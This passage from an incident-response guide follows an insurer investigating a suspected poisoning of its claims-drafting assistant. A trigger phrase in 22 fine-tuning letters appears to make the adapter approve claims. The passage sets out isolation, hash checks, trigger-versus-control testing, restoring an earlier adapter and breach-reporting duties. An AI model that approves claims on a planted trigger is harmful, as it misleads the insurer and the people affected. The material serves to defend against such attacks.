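1. An administrator cancels the assistant's access to the claims database and mail tool, and handlers draft letters themselves.
2. An engineer copies every component and log to storage that nobody can edit, then hashes the copies. The team does not delete or retrain anything yet.
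3. The engineer compares the hashes with the release record. In this case they all match, so nobody replaced a file after the release.
4. The team loads the copies on an isolated machine, with dummy tools that record requests but cannot carry them out.
5. It runs 200 old emails twice, once with the suspicious phrase added and once with a harmless phrase of similar length. It then changes one component at a time.

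The results might look like this:

| Version tested | Approvals with the suspicious phrase | Approvals with the harmless phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant as it was running | 184 of 200 | 121 of 200 |
| Same assistant with an empty index | 183 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Base model without the adapter | 123 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| Previous adapter, trained before the seventh batch of letters | 120 of 200 | 122 of 200 |

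The effect almost disappears without the current adapter, but emptying the index makes no real difference. This suggests that the seventh batch is the source, but does not completely rule out the base model, because somebody could have designed it with a weakness that appears only after certain further training.

If the assistant ran on a commercial provider's service, the insurer could test different emails and index entries but could not remove parts of the provider's model. The insurer would need the provider to keep the old version available and check its own records, so the contract should require both.

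### Restoring service

The previous adapter is the obvious replacement, since it passed the test. The engineers should restore it with the exact base model and tokeniser that the insurer tested it with, then repeat the security tests. They should check the old index before restoring it, because it may contain last year's payout limits, and add back the legitimate changes made since that version.

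Even the oldest saved adapter may be compromised, because the attack may have begun before the earliest backup. If every saved adapter showed the effect, the insurer could use the base model alone or leave drafting to its handlers.

To deal with letters already sent, the team should also find every draft written since the current adapter went live that contains the phrase, review the payments and keep those letters out of future training data. If the tool log shows requests for unrelated claims, the team should replace the assistant's credentials and also treat the matter as possible data theft.

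Lawyers need to know early, because the reporting rules differ. Legal 500 notes that breach laws generally apply when someone obtains personal information, which may not happen in a poisoning attack. It also notes that the AI Act's incident rules focus on safety harms. EU and UK data protection law is broader, since it also covers unlawful alteration of personal data. If somebody tampered with customers' letters, the insurer may have only 72 hours after learning of it to notify the regulator.

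Legal 500 recommends practising with scenarios that existing notification rules don't clearly cover, and having machine-learning experts available alongside ordinary investigators. An afternoon's exercise would be enough for the insurer to discover that none of its staff know how to restore the previous adapter.

### Why the cause may remain uncertain

The seventh batch contains 22 letters with the phrase. All are approvals, and one handler wrote 19 of them. The team reruns the cleaning script on the originals and gets the recorded hash, so the contractor did not alter the letters. The team then trains three new adapters without the 22 letters and three with them, using different random seeds. Only the adapters trained with the letters show the effect.

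This is strong evidence that the letters caused the behaviour, but not that anybody intended it. The handler may have invented surveys to help a friend, or she may have specialised in water damage and approved 19 honest claims with real surveys attached. The adapter's training data included only the letters, so it could have learned to rely on the phrase without checking for an attached survey.

Testing the model cannot show which explanation is right, because the same letters would produce the same weights whatever the handler intended. The insurer has to look for the surveys, question the surveyors and trace the payments. If the files no longer exist or the handler has left, the insurer may never find out.

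The insurer can fix the assistant without first establishing what she intended. It can remove or correct the letters, train a new adapter and have ordinary software check that a survey is attached before anyone approves a claim that relies on one. Its report should describe the 22 letters as the probable cause and leave the question of fraud open until there is evidence from outside the model.
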